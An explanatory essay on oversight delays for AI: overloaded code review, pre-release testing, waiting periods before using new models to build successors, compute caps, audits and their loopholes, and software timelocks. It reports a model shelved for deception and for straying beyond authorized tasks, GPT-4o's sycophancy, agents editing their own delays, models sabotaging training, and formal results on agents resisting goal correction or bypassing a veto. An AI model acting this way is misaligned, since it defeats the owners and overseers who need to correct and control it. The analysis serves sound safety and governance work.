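A model release at least gets concentrated attention for a few weeks. Reviewers of everyday changes face a constant stream of them, and AI has made that stream much larger.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Ten months later, in April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled. The company had also gained developers, so total proposed code changes were 3.1 times as high as in early 2025, while the number of reviewers was only 1.5 times as high.

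| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| A person reviewed the change and left a comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment than before. Reviewers were still reading carefully, but they could do only a fixed amount of it, so the extra changes went through without a careful read. On these figures, the number of changes that received no comment from a person roughly quadrupled.

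The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. That is a good sign, and it may mean that the AI reviewers caught the faults that people no longer looked for. But it is weak evidence about faults that take a year to appear, or that nobody traces to a particular change. He and colleagues also warn that the company was unusually well suited to AI tools, with many new projects and no limits on spending.

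To solve its problem, this company would have needed more reviewers or fewer changes that required human review. A longer delay would not have helped, because when changes arrive faster than people can read them, a longer wait only lengthens the queue and each change still gets the same few minutes.

AI reviewers can get more reading done, and they are most useful where somebody can check the result, for example by running the code. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested AI models on a task with no such check, which was judging which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs. Another human researcher would have agreed with them on an estimated 77%.

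Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents. With only 92 pairs, each score could easily be off by 10 percentage points, so the test can't reliably rank the models, but almost none did clearly better than guessing.

The researchers also had trouble judging the proposals. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with each other. It rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Two reviewers who have time to talk can therefore catch errors that neither would catch alone, which is a reason to include discussion time in a review period.

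Choosing between research proposals differs from finding a fault in a model, but both require judging what might go wrong in untested circumstances. If AI reviewers are weak at that, a developer shouldn't treat a thousand of them as equal to a few experts with access and time.

### One model stopped, another withdrawn

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said this was because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November instead.

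Here the tests found a problem before release, and people with the authority to stop the release did so. Outsiders can't tell how serious the harm would have been. But OpenAI gave up a flagship release in a competitive market, so the decision is unlikely to have been for show.

In April 2025, OpenAI's review let through an update that made GPT-4o sycophantic, or too flattering. The updated model also endorsed users' doubts, anger and bad ideas. Users noticed within a couple of days, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on April 28, three days after the update.

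OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the evaluation and trial results.

Another month of the same testing would probably not have changed the decision, because the user trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, at least at first. OpenAI needed a test that counted how often the model agreed with something false or unwise, and a rule that let the expert testers' doubts delay a release.

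The failure was only partly one of detection. The testers who felt that something was off had, in a sense, found the fault before the window closed. In the earlier formula for stopping a bad change, the weak point was q, the chance that someone with authority acts on the discovery.

### When more time isn't enough

A longer window helps most when reviewers have a method that works but haven't finished applying it. SecureBio's refusal test needed only four days because it already existed. Apollo might have reached a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 if it had had a few more weeks to build its experiments. A longer window also gives reviewers time to read code, repeat a surprising result and argue about what it means.

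Reviewers need better methods and deeper access to find hidden objectives, sandbagging and behavior that changes during tests. A developer that wants a useful review of these faults should give testers the training data, the model's unedited reasoning and a version without safeguards before the veto window opens. To detect the slow drift that many small edits can cause, reviewers need an older version for comparison more than another week with the newest one.

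Some faults are so rare that only large-scale use will reveal them. If a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million, 10,000 tests have only a 1% chance of showing it. A chatbot that handles 100 million conversations a day would do it about 100 times a day.

A developer can use this fact by releasing a model to a small share of users first. If the release covered 1% of those conversations, the fault would occur about seven times in a week. If detection depended on users, and they reported one case in 20, the chance of at least one report that week would be about 30%. Automatic monitoring that caught half of the cases would raise the chance of detection to about 97%.

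Early users in a staged release play the same role as people who install a new package on its first day, and some of them may be harmed. That is acceptable for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery only if the developer can restore the old version quickly and tells users that they have a trial version. A staged release is a poor way to find out whether a model will help someone build a weapon or break into other companies' systems, because one occurrence may do lasting damage. A developer that can't yet test well enough for those faults should keep the dangerous ability switched off when the waiting period ends.

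## How much would a waiting period slow AI that builds better AI?

Making a developer wait before it uses its newest model to help build the next one gives reviewers time to look for faults. The wait may also slow overall AI progress, because researchers have to keep working with an older model, but the slowdown is probably modest. In one forecast, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by about four months.

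### What would have to wait, and for how long?

Recursive self-improvement means using AI models to improve the next generation of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed limiting its speed as one of five principles for US legislation. In the passage Lifland quotes, Amodei describes a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for data filtering and other routine jobs. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding, and the successor would do the same. Amodei says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

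Amodei proposes a compromise between these extremes, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. During that time, a developer could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Because the ban covers only work on capabilities, researchers could use the new model for safety work from the first day. The developer could also sell the model during the wait, if it met the law's other requirements.

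Anthropic will wait 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and the delay could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The wait is a voluntary experiment, so Anthropic could drop it.

On the same day, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company wanted time to strengthen its security and improve the model's alignment, and that no specific incident had prompted the decision. This delay postpones a single training run, while the 14-day period starts once a model exists and applies to each new frontier model.

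*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter design. The developer files a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, and for the next X days may use that checkpoint internally only for safety testing. X would start at 10 and might rise to 90, because more capable models may have faults that take longer to find, such as those that appear only in long tasks or when many agents work together.

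The developer could keep training the model during a waiting period. The waiting period could also block training of the next checkpoint, but annawang expected developers to respond by submitting fewer checkpoints for testing. Training methods would also improve during the delay, so the next model could be a larger advance.

In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. For example, a developer might have just trained a repaired model that could counter another model already doing damage. After the early release, a standards body or legislature would confirm or revoke it.

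The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has suggested a much longer wait. One tentative idea in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) was a rule that would allow only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier to conduct or assist AI research.

| Proposal | Length | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principle for legislation | 60 to 90 days at first | Using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones |
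| Anthropic's trial | 14 days | The same, at Anthropic only |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, once | The training of one model |
| The rule from annawang | 10 days at first, perhaps 90 later | All internal use except safety testing |
| The lag from Lifland and colleagues | Nine months | Any part in AI research |

### A simple model of the slowdown

Researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use. How much the wait slows them depends on how far that model is behind the newest one.

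Suppose research speed is proportional to the capability of the model that researchers use. Let C(t) be the capability of the newest model on day t. With no wait, capability grows at the rate

dC/dt = k × C(t)

where k measures how quickly research turns one model into a better one. This is ordinary exponential growth, and capability doubles every ln 2 / k days. With k = 0.01, that is 69 days.

If every model has to wait L days, researchers on day t are using the model from day t − L, so

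dC/dt = k × C(t − L)

Capability still grows exponentially once it has settled into a steady pattern, but at a lower rate, g. Substituting C = e^(gt) gives g = k × e^(−gL), and rearranging gives gL × e^(gL) = kL. The Lambert function, W, solves equations of this form. W(x) is the number w for which w × e^w = x. The growth rate is therefore

g = W(kL) / L

With a 60-day wait, kL is 0.6 and W(0.6) is about 0.40, so g is about 0.0067 and capability doubles every 104 days.

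| Wait | Capability of the model in use, compared with the newest | Doubling time | Time to a tenfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 69 days | 230 days |
| 14 days | 88% | 78 days | 261 days |
| 60 days | 67% | 104 days | 344 days |
| 90 days | 59% | 118 days | 391 days |
| 270 days | 37% | 188 days | 624 days |

The 60-day wait adds about 114 days to the time a tenfold improvement takes. The delay is longer than 60 days because every later model also has to wait, and each is the product of slower research. Progress comes nowhere near stopping, since the researchers always have a model two-thirds as capable as the newest one. A wait of about eight months would add a full year.

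If the wait is short, a wait of L days adds roughly L × ln M days to the time capability takes to grow M-fold, whatever the value of k. For a tenfold gain, ln M is 2.3, so each day in the waiting period adds a little over two days. The total delay therefore depends mainly on how much progress is still to come, and a company that adopts the wait shortly before reaching a dangerous level of capability gets little delay.

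Proportionally, though, a wait slows fast progress much more than slow progress. If capability would otherwise double about every two years, a 60-day wait lengthens the doubling time by around 6%. If it would otherwise double every week, the same wait roughly quadruples the doubling time, to 29 days. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction from running away. The comparison is fair in this model, because the wait hardly affects ordinary progress but prevents the most extreme acceleration.

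The value of k is invented, and the model leaves out everything except AI. People also do research, and they need computing power to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Research labor here includes the work of both people and AI. If a 60-day wait cut that labor to 67% of its normal level and left computing power unchanged, progress would run at about 80% of full speed.

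Estimates of AI's contribution also differ. METR estimated that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute, and that this reduces AI's share to less than half. If so, a rule about which model researchers may use would slow them less than METR's figure suggests.

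### What the forecasts assume

Lifland estimates that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide distributions.

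The estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so smaller improvements could go straight into use.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, forecast the delay to a later milestone, artificial superintelligence (ASI). In their simulations, a 60-day wait delayed ASI by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of rapid AI progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's. If that model is wrong about how much research depends on the newest AI, both forecasts are wrong in the same direction.

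Their figures come to 2.1 days of delay for each day of a 60-day wait and 2.6 for each day of a 14-day wait. The simple model gives 1.9 and 2.2 for a tenfold improvement. The tenfold target is arbitrary, so the close match is partly luck. But in both models, short waits cause slightly more delay per day of waiting than long ones, and a wait of a couple of months does not cause years of delay.

In his first essay on pacing, Amodei argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals wouldn't add that much time. The agency's power to lengthen the wait could change this, but only if the agency used it before most of the progress had happened.

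Anthropic's six-week training delay has an even smaller effect on progress. Lifland reports that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though his estimate is probably a little low. The effect is small because researchers can keep improving their methods during those six weeks and use the better methods when training starts. The delay may still be worthwhile for security, since a company that expects attempts to steal a model has good reason to fix its defenses before the model exists.

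### Time to inspect, or slower progress?

"Pacing" has become a popular word for slowing AI down, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it would involve. Opponents misstate what its supporters want, and supporters promise benefits it wouldn't bring. Waiting periods can be confused in the same way because they serve two aims.

The first aim is to inspect a model before it influences its successors. A model with a hidden fault could write flawed training code or damage the data for the next model, and the fault would then be much harder to trace. A wait can prevent this even if it barely delays superintelligence. Catching such a model would be well worth a two-week delay. But Anthropic's 14-day period includes only ten working days, half the number appropriate for most serious risks under the EU's code of practice.

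The second aim is to give everyone else more time. Safety researchers could develop better methods, legislators could pass laws and governments could negotiate. This doesn't require anyone to examine the waiting model, but the wait has to be long. Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risks very small, and a wait of 60 or 90 days provides far less.

A waiting period can slow progress without giving reviewers enough time. If a company files a new checkpoint every week under a 60-day wait, progress slows exactly as the simple model predicts, but a single team of reviewers has only a week for each checkpoint.

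The value of the second aim depends on what people do with the time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a lab that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline case, shifting compute from customers to safety research, with more of the shift early on, cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without changing when new capabilities arrived. When the probability started at 25%, it fell to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

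This suggests that a delay by itself adds little if the lab already puts enough compute into safety. The conclusion depends on the assumption that more safety compute reliably produces knowledge that makes later models safer. If safety research depends instead on slow experiments or on people who need months to understand a result, extra compute is a poor substitute for time. Gan's model also can't represent the time a legislature needs.

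### Capping research compute instead

A more direct way to slow progress is to limit the resources that go into it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress, by a year. That is about three times the delay to superintelligence that Gould and Bostock found for a 60-day wait. However, the two delays are measured to different milestones, and both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's work.

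In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research. Cutting that share to 15% would leave researchers with about 23% of their former compute. Under the equation Tadepalli uses, this alone would slow progress to about 52% of its former speed. The true effect would probably be larger, because the AI agents doing the research also run on this compute. If their work fell in proportion to the compute, progress would slow to about 23% of its former speed.

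Unlike a waiting period, a cap leaves most of a company's compute unavailable for its main research, but the company can sell the freed compute. In a second example with a somewhat looser cap, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for research on other subjects, such as safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Customers would get more use of today's AI but wait longer for better AI.

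A percentage cap on compute for capability research also becomes looser as a company grows. If the company's total compute doubles every year, so does the amount it can use for this research.

In the AI Futures Project's *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. They prefer using both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has benefits in the long run. In the simple model, a waiting period slows research little at first because researchers still have the same AI model as the day before. They lose more only as the newest model pulls ahead of the one they can use.

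They also discuss a freeze, under which companies may not use any model above a chosen capability level for AI research. Unlike a waiting period, which eventually lets every model through, a freeze holds the research tools at that level until someone raises it. Research could continue under a freeze, but better AI would no longer speed it up.

However, a cap does not ensure that new models are inspected before they are used. A company that stays within its 15% could start using an untested model to build its successor an hour after training ends. Anyone who wants both inspection and a substantial slowdown therefore has good reason to combine the two policies.

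### Checking that a company really waits

On a blockchain, the timelock enforces the delay, but no software keeps a company's researchers from using its newest model during a waiting period unless the company installs it. Outsiders therefore need some way to check that the company is waiting.

The obvious way to cheat is to run the model during its waiting period on computers that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule that never mentions compute, such as a delay on internal use, therefore needs a verified account of how a company allocates its compute.

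*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a longer version of the compute proposal with the same title, explains how this could work. The company logs every job on its AI chips. When staff use a model internally, the log records the account, the model, the time, the data and any research jobs that the model started. AI and human reviewers sort the jobs into capability research and other work. The company then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it counted as other work. An outside auditor checks the report.

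An auditor could enforce a waiting period by searching the same log for research jobs started by a model still in its waiting period. The search would also have to cover the training data each job used. Otherwise a company could train an older, permitted model to imitate the new model's answers and get much of the benefit without waiting.

Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a determined attempt to cheat, because a company could rent computers elsewhere or label capability research as something else. With stronger auditing, they estimate the error could stay at about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reports 15% might really be using 21%, so a cap would be less strict but would still limit use.

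The same error is more serious for a waiting period than for a cap, which fails gradually as cheating increases. Even 1% of a large company's compute is enough to ask a new model for thousands of research ideas, and the company's researchers could try out the best ones with the older model. A few good ideas can defeat much of the purpose of the wait.

Permitted safety testing can cause a similar leak. To find out whether a model could speed up AI research, testers have to give it research problems, and some of its solutions will be good. A researcher who sees a better way to filter training data could use it during the 60-day wait. The company could reduce this leak by testing with problems it has already solved, or by assigning the tests to people who don't work on its next model.

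Any rule that lets training continue also has a gap. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, so its own output helps improve it. The rule from annawang doesn't count further training of a checkpoint's own weights as internal use. A developer could therefore keep one model in training for months, with the model helping to improve itself, and never have to wait.

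### Significantly more capable than what?

Amodei's waiting period applies to a model with significantly greater capabilities, which leaves open how to measure the difference and which model to use for comparison. If the law compared each model with the one before it, small improvements could add up, as an agent's edits can. With a threshold of 10%, a company could make ten successive improvements of 9% each and more than double its models' capability without ever triggering the waiting period.

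The rule from annawang avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The second 9% improvement would then trigger the rule, because the two together come to almost 19%. If any checkpoint of a new model crosses the threshold, the rule covers all of them. A developer that wrongly says its model isn't covered would pay a penalty. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt.

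Measurement is still a problem. A model could improve greatly at AI research but barely on a general test, or a company could avoid running the test that would show the improvement. Applying the wait to every new checkpoint, as Lifland's forecast assumes, would avoid this problem but would also delay small corrections.

Some threshold may be tolerable here because a mistake has limited consequences. If an auditor wrongly decides that a model is significantly more capable, the company loses 60 days of using it for research. Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. That requires judging whether a model is safe enough, which is much harder than judging whether it is better than the last one. Lifland prefers compute caps to that part of the plan.

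### Should the public get the model first?

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports the waiting period but would also require that the public be able to use a model for at least 90 days before a company uses that model to build its successor.

Patel, a podcaster, expects that without his rule, leading companies will stop releasing models close to their best. Preparing a model for the public takes a lot of work on safeguards, products and legal questions, and little of it helps the company build the next model. As progress speeds up, a lag of a few months also means a larger difference in capability between the public models and the companies' best. Under Patel's rule, a company that wanted to move quickly would have to release quickly, so the public would see what was coming.

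Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* makes a similar proposal. Brinton uses a chart in METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that, between late February and late September 2026, the company's best internal model was ahead of its best public one by an average of about five points on the chart's capability index. Brinton admits that requiring public release would not be enough on its own to pace AI.

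One objection is that some models may be too dangerous to release. Patel replies that if a company can't trust its safeguards for public use, it has even less reason to trust the model to build its successor, because the model could corrupt training data or leave itself a way out of its restrictions. He describes the problems of public release as a subset of the problems of internal use.

That claim is a little too strong. A public model has to resist misuse by millions of users, some of whom want to build weapons, while a company can choose which employees use an internal one. A model could therefore be fairly safe to use internally but dangerous to release. Patel's point about monitoring is stronger. If a company can't tell when its model is helping a criminal, it may not notice when the model is sabotaging a training run.

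Public use would also help inspection by exposing rare faults. But Patel would allow the public version to refuse to do advanced AI research. The public would then learn little about how the model behaves when it does that research, so testers would still have to examine the internal version.

### Rivals who don't wait

If American companies wait and Chinese ones don't, the Americans could lose their lead. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI technology while it seeks cooperation with China on safety.

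In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Parrack argues that compute matters more than a small lead in research, and that the United States has about nine times as much compute as China. More compute means more AI researchers and experiments at once, and more AI workers in the rest of the economy. This advantage should matter more as AI does more of the work. Parrack notes that the argument could fail if China pooled its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, if export controls failed, or if the United States slowed down too much by accident.

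A waiting period in the United States may also slow foreign rivals. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models, either by training their own on the answers or by stealing models and methods. If American models improve more slowly, these companies have less to copy. Patel's condition would weaken this effect, because anyone can question a public model. Even if the model refuses to do AI research, a rival could train on its useful answers about other subjects.

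On these arguments, a delay of about four months seems tolerable as long as the export controls hold, but the arguments don't extend to a delay of several years. Lifland thinks the American lead over China is far too short for the slowdown that safety requires. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume American development as slowly as possible without losing.

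The disagreement with Amodei is mostly about how hard alignment is. If a year or two of careful work can make very advanced AI safe, one country can accept that delay on its own. If it takes much longer, waiting periods in one country can only give governments time to reach an agreement. That agreement would need the same logs and audits as a domestic rule, and each government would also have to trust inspections inside the other's data centers.

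### Would the rule protect the companies that asked for it?

In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its own dominance. This is a common worry about regulation, because a large company can pay for auditors and lawyers more easily than a small one and may help write the rules.

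The effect of a waiting period depends largely on which existing model the law compares a new one with. If the law uses the same company's last model, the rule would help the leading company stay ahead. A smaller company that had nearly caught up with Anthropic would have to wait 60 days before using its new model for research, even though Anthropic was already using a better one.

If the law instead compares each new model with the best one that any company has already held for the full period, only the leaders have to wait. Smaller companies and new competitors could catch up to that level without delay, which would shrink the lead. Anthropic would still gain from having its closest competitors wait as long as it does. This version is less useful for inspection, because a follower's model can have faults that the leader's doesn't. The law could address both concerns by requiring a short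 wait for every frontier model, perhaps the 14 days that Anthropic is trying, and a longer one only for models that advance the frontier.

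## Can a system that rewrites itself be bound by a delay?

A regulator can fine a company that ignores a waiting period, but it can't fine an AI agent that edits its own software, so other software has to enforce the delay. In the email case, the delay is stored as the number seven in a file. If the agent can edit that file, it can set the delay to zero and then immediately delete the line about new addresses.

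A delay binds a system only if the system can't change the delay, the clock, the record of pending changes or the list of people with a veto.

| Part of the lock | What happens if the agent controls it | Usual safeguard on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Changes can take effect at once | A change to the delay has to wait like any other |
| Clock | Seven days can pass in a second | The blockchain supplies the time |
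| Record | The change that runs may differ from the one the owner read | The timelock stores a hash of the change |
| Veto list | The owner's objection may no longer count | Changes to the list also go through the delay |

An email agent runs on an ordinary computer, which provides none of these safeguards automatically. The simplest substitute is to keep all four parts on a separate system, perhaps at the mail provider, where the agent can submit changes but has no permission to edit anything.

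### A shorter delay has to wait too

Owners sometimes have good reasons to change a delay, and OpenZeppelin's timelock lets them do so as long as the change itself waits.

Suppose the delay is D, and at time t somebody queues a cut to a shorter delay, D′. The cut can take effect at t + D. A change queued at that moment has to wait another D′, so nothing queued under the shorter delay can run before

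t + D + D′

If a proposal to cut the delay from seven days to one is queued on day 0, it takes effect on day 7, and the next change can run on day 8. Shortening the delay first doesn't let an attacker act sooner, because a malicious upgrade queued on day 0 could have run on day 7.

The attacker does gain secrecy, because people get seven days' notice of the cut in the delay but only one day to study the upgrade that follows. In the earlier example, reviewers had a 56% chance of stopping a bad upgrade in seven days and no chance in one. Reviewers therefore have to judge a cut by the worst change that could follow it. That is hard when the cut looks routine, and MakerDAO's voters have changed their delay many times for ordinary reasons.

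A cut to the delay also shouldn't apply to changes that are already waiting. Otherwise, an upgrade queued on day 6, which users expect on day 13, could run on day 7. OpenZeppelin's timelock for Sui prevents this by fixing each change's dates when somebody schedules it.

Some projects make the delay even harder to shorten. Braintrust wrote its seven-day minimum into the timelock's code, so a vote can't simply lower it. But a fixed minimum doesn't help if the owners can immediately transfer control to an account with no timelock, as Drift may have done.

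IPOR's *Timelocks and execution delays* describes another rule, from a blockchain finance project. A newly appointed administrator there has to wait before using the role, and a cut to that wait takes effect only after

max(5 days, D − D′)

A cut in the delay from 14 days to 3 takes effect after 11 days. An administrator appointed right then can act three days later, on day 14, the same day as if they had been appointed at the start under the old delay. Cutting the delay therefore never gets a new administrator into place sooner.

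Under both formulas, reviewers get no more than D′ to examine changes queued after a cut to the delay. One remedy is to apply the old delay to everything queued in the first D days after the cut. For an AI agent, it is simpler to require the owner's approval for any cut, as the email agent's three tiers do. Cuts should be rare, so this would seldom bother the owner.

A longer delay can also cause trouble. If a mistaken or hostile change set the delay to a thousand years, nobody could repair the system or shorten the delay. A maximum, such as Compound's 30 days, prevents this.

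### A flaw in the lock itself

In August 2021, an outside researcher reported a flaw in OpenZeppelin's TimelockController. Anyone with the executor role could reduce the delay to zero without waiting and then take over the other roles. The contract ran a batch of changes before checking whether the batch was ready, so the batch could first alter the timelock's own settings and records to pass the check.

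The contract had been available for nine months, and OpenZeppelin's tests ran every line of it, but running every line doesn't test every order in which the lines can affect one another. The fix added one check before the batch starts.

Of the 316 copies that OpenZeppelin found, nine let anyone act as executor, so a stranger could have seized them. As far as the company could tell, none of the nine had assets at risk. In most of the others, a single account held both the proposer and executor roles, so outsiders couldn't exploit the flaw. But a project's own team still could, so users couldn't rely on the delay in any of the 316.

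One affected team needed to close its open executor role, but the timelock would have delayed the repair while the flaw remained exploitable. The team used the flaw to make the change immediately.

OpenZeppelin responded by requiring more reviewers for major changes. This precaution matters more for an AI system, because the model that a lock restrains may also write much of the company's code. People who don't depend on that model's work should review the lock, especially anything that lets it change its own settings. The review is easier if the lock's code is short and its owners seldom change it. A lock that nobody could change would be safe from tampering, but nobody could repair a flaw like this one.

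### Would an agent want to change its own goal?

A lock is under less strain if the system behind it has no reason to remove it. Everitt and three colleagues at the Australian National University studied this mathematically. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, imagined agents that can change themselves in any way at any time. Each agent has a utility function, a rule that scores every situation from 0 to 1, and it chooses the action with the highest expected total:

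E[s₁ + γs₂ + γ²s₃ + …]

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the scores at each step, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. If γ is 0.9, the highest possible total is 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

One example is an agent that earns its score by winning at chess. It discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always gives a score of 1. Whether it does so depends on how it evaluates the future.

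| Type of agent | How it evaluates a change to itself | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterward | Makes the change, because every future then scores 1 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, but without foreseeing that it will act differently | Sees no difference, so it may damage itself by accident |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing how it will act | Refuses, because it would win fewer games |

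Suppose the chess agent would average 0.6 per step over ten steps if it kept its goal of winning, and 0.1 if it dropped that goal. A realistic agent compares totals of 6 and 1 and keeps the goal, while a hedonistic agent expects the full 10 from dropping it.

Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent makes only changes that are harmless by the standard of its original goal. This is reassuring if the designers chose the right goal, but if they try to correct a wrong one, the agent will resist for the same reason that it does not change its goal on its own.

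The proof doesn't protect a veto either. If an email agent's only goal is to clear the inbox quickly, both the rule about new addresses and the seven-day delay slow it down. Removing them would be harmless by the agent's standard but not by the owner's. The same presumably applies to an agent that builds its successor, since the agent would pass on its own goal whether or not people still wanted that goal.

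### When does it pay to wait for a veto?

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a goal that would give an agent a reason to keep the veto. Their robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. The last option is much like a veto window.

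Take a change that is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Making it immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

on average, and dropping it is worth 0. If the agent waits for an owner who always judges correctly, the good version goes ahead and the owner stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The owner's decision is valuable because it gives the agent information that it lacks.

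Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the change is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero when e is about 0.43. If the owner is less reliable than that, the agent does better to drop the change. For an agent that is more confident in the change, the alternative to waiting is to make the change immediately.

| Agent's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
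|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its own judgment gains nothing by waiting for a human's decision, even if the human never errs, and any chance of a mistaken veto makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this. They also proved that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better when the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

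They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. Waiting benefits the robot only when the human's decisions carry enough information to make up for that loss. The paper's example of a case where they don't is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can already work out what to do, and the toddler can't judge its driving.

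A robot that has little idea what people want isn't much use to them, so designers have reason not to make every agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Mistaken vetoes and long waits

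The error rate e covers two kinds of mistake that affect the agent differently. Let m be the chance that the owner misses a bad change, and v the chance that the owner vetoes a good one. For an agent that is 90% confident, the gain from waiting over acting at once is

2 × (1 − m) − 9v

If the owner misses half of the bad changes but never vetoes a good one, the agent still gains 1 by waiting. If the owner catches every bad change but vetoes a quarter of the good ones, the agent loses 0.25 by waiting. So this kind of agent has a reason to bypass the veto if the owner often rejects good changes, but not if the owner only misses bad ones.

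That is an awkward basis for oversight, because an overconfident agent sees a correct veto as a mistake. It therefore has the least reason to wait when the owner most needs the veto.

A timelock also makes the agent wait for days, while the human in the original game answers without any penalty to the agent. Suppose each day of delay subtracts 0.4 points. Seven days subtract 2.8, which is more than the 2 points that a 90% confident agent could gain from a perfect judge. A 60% confident agent could gain 6 points, so it would still net 3.2. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) includes penalties of this kind, one when the AI asks and another when the human steps in. A long delay gives reviewers more time but also gives a confident agent more to gain by avoiding it, which is another reason to let small, reversible edits through at once.

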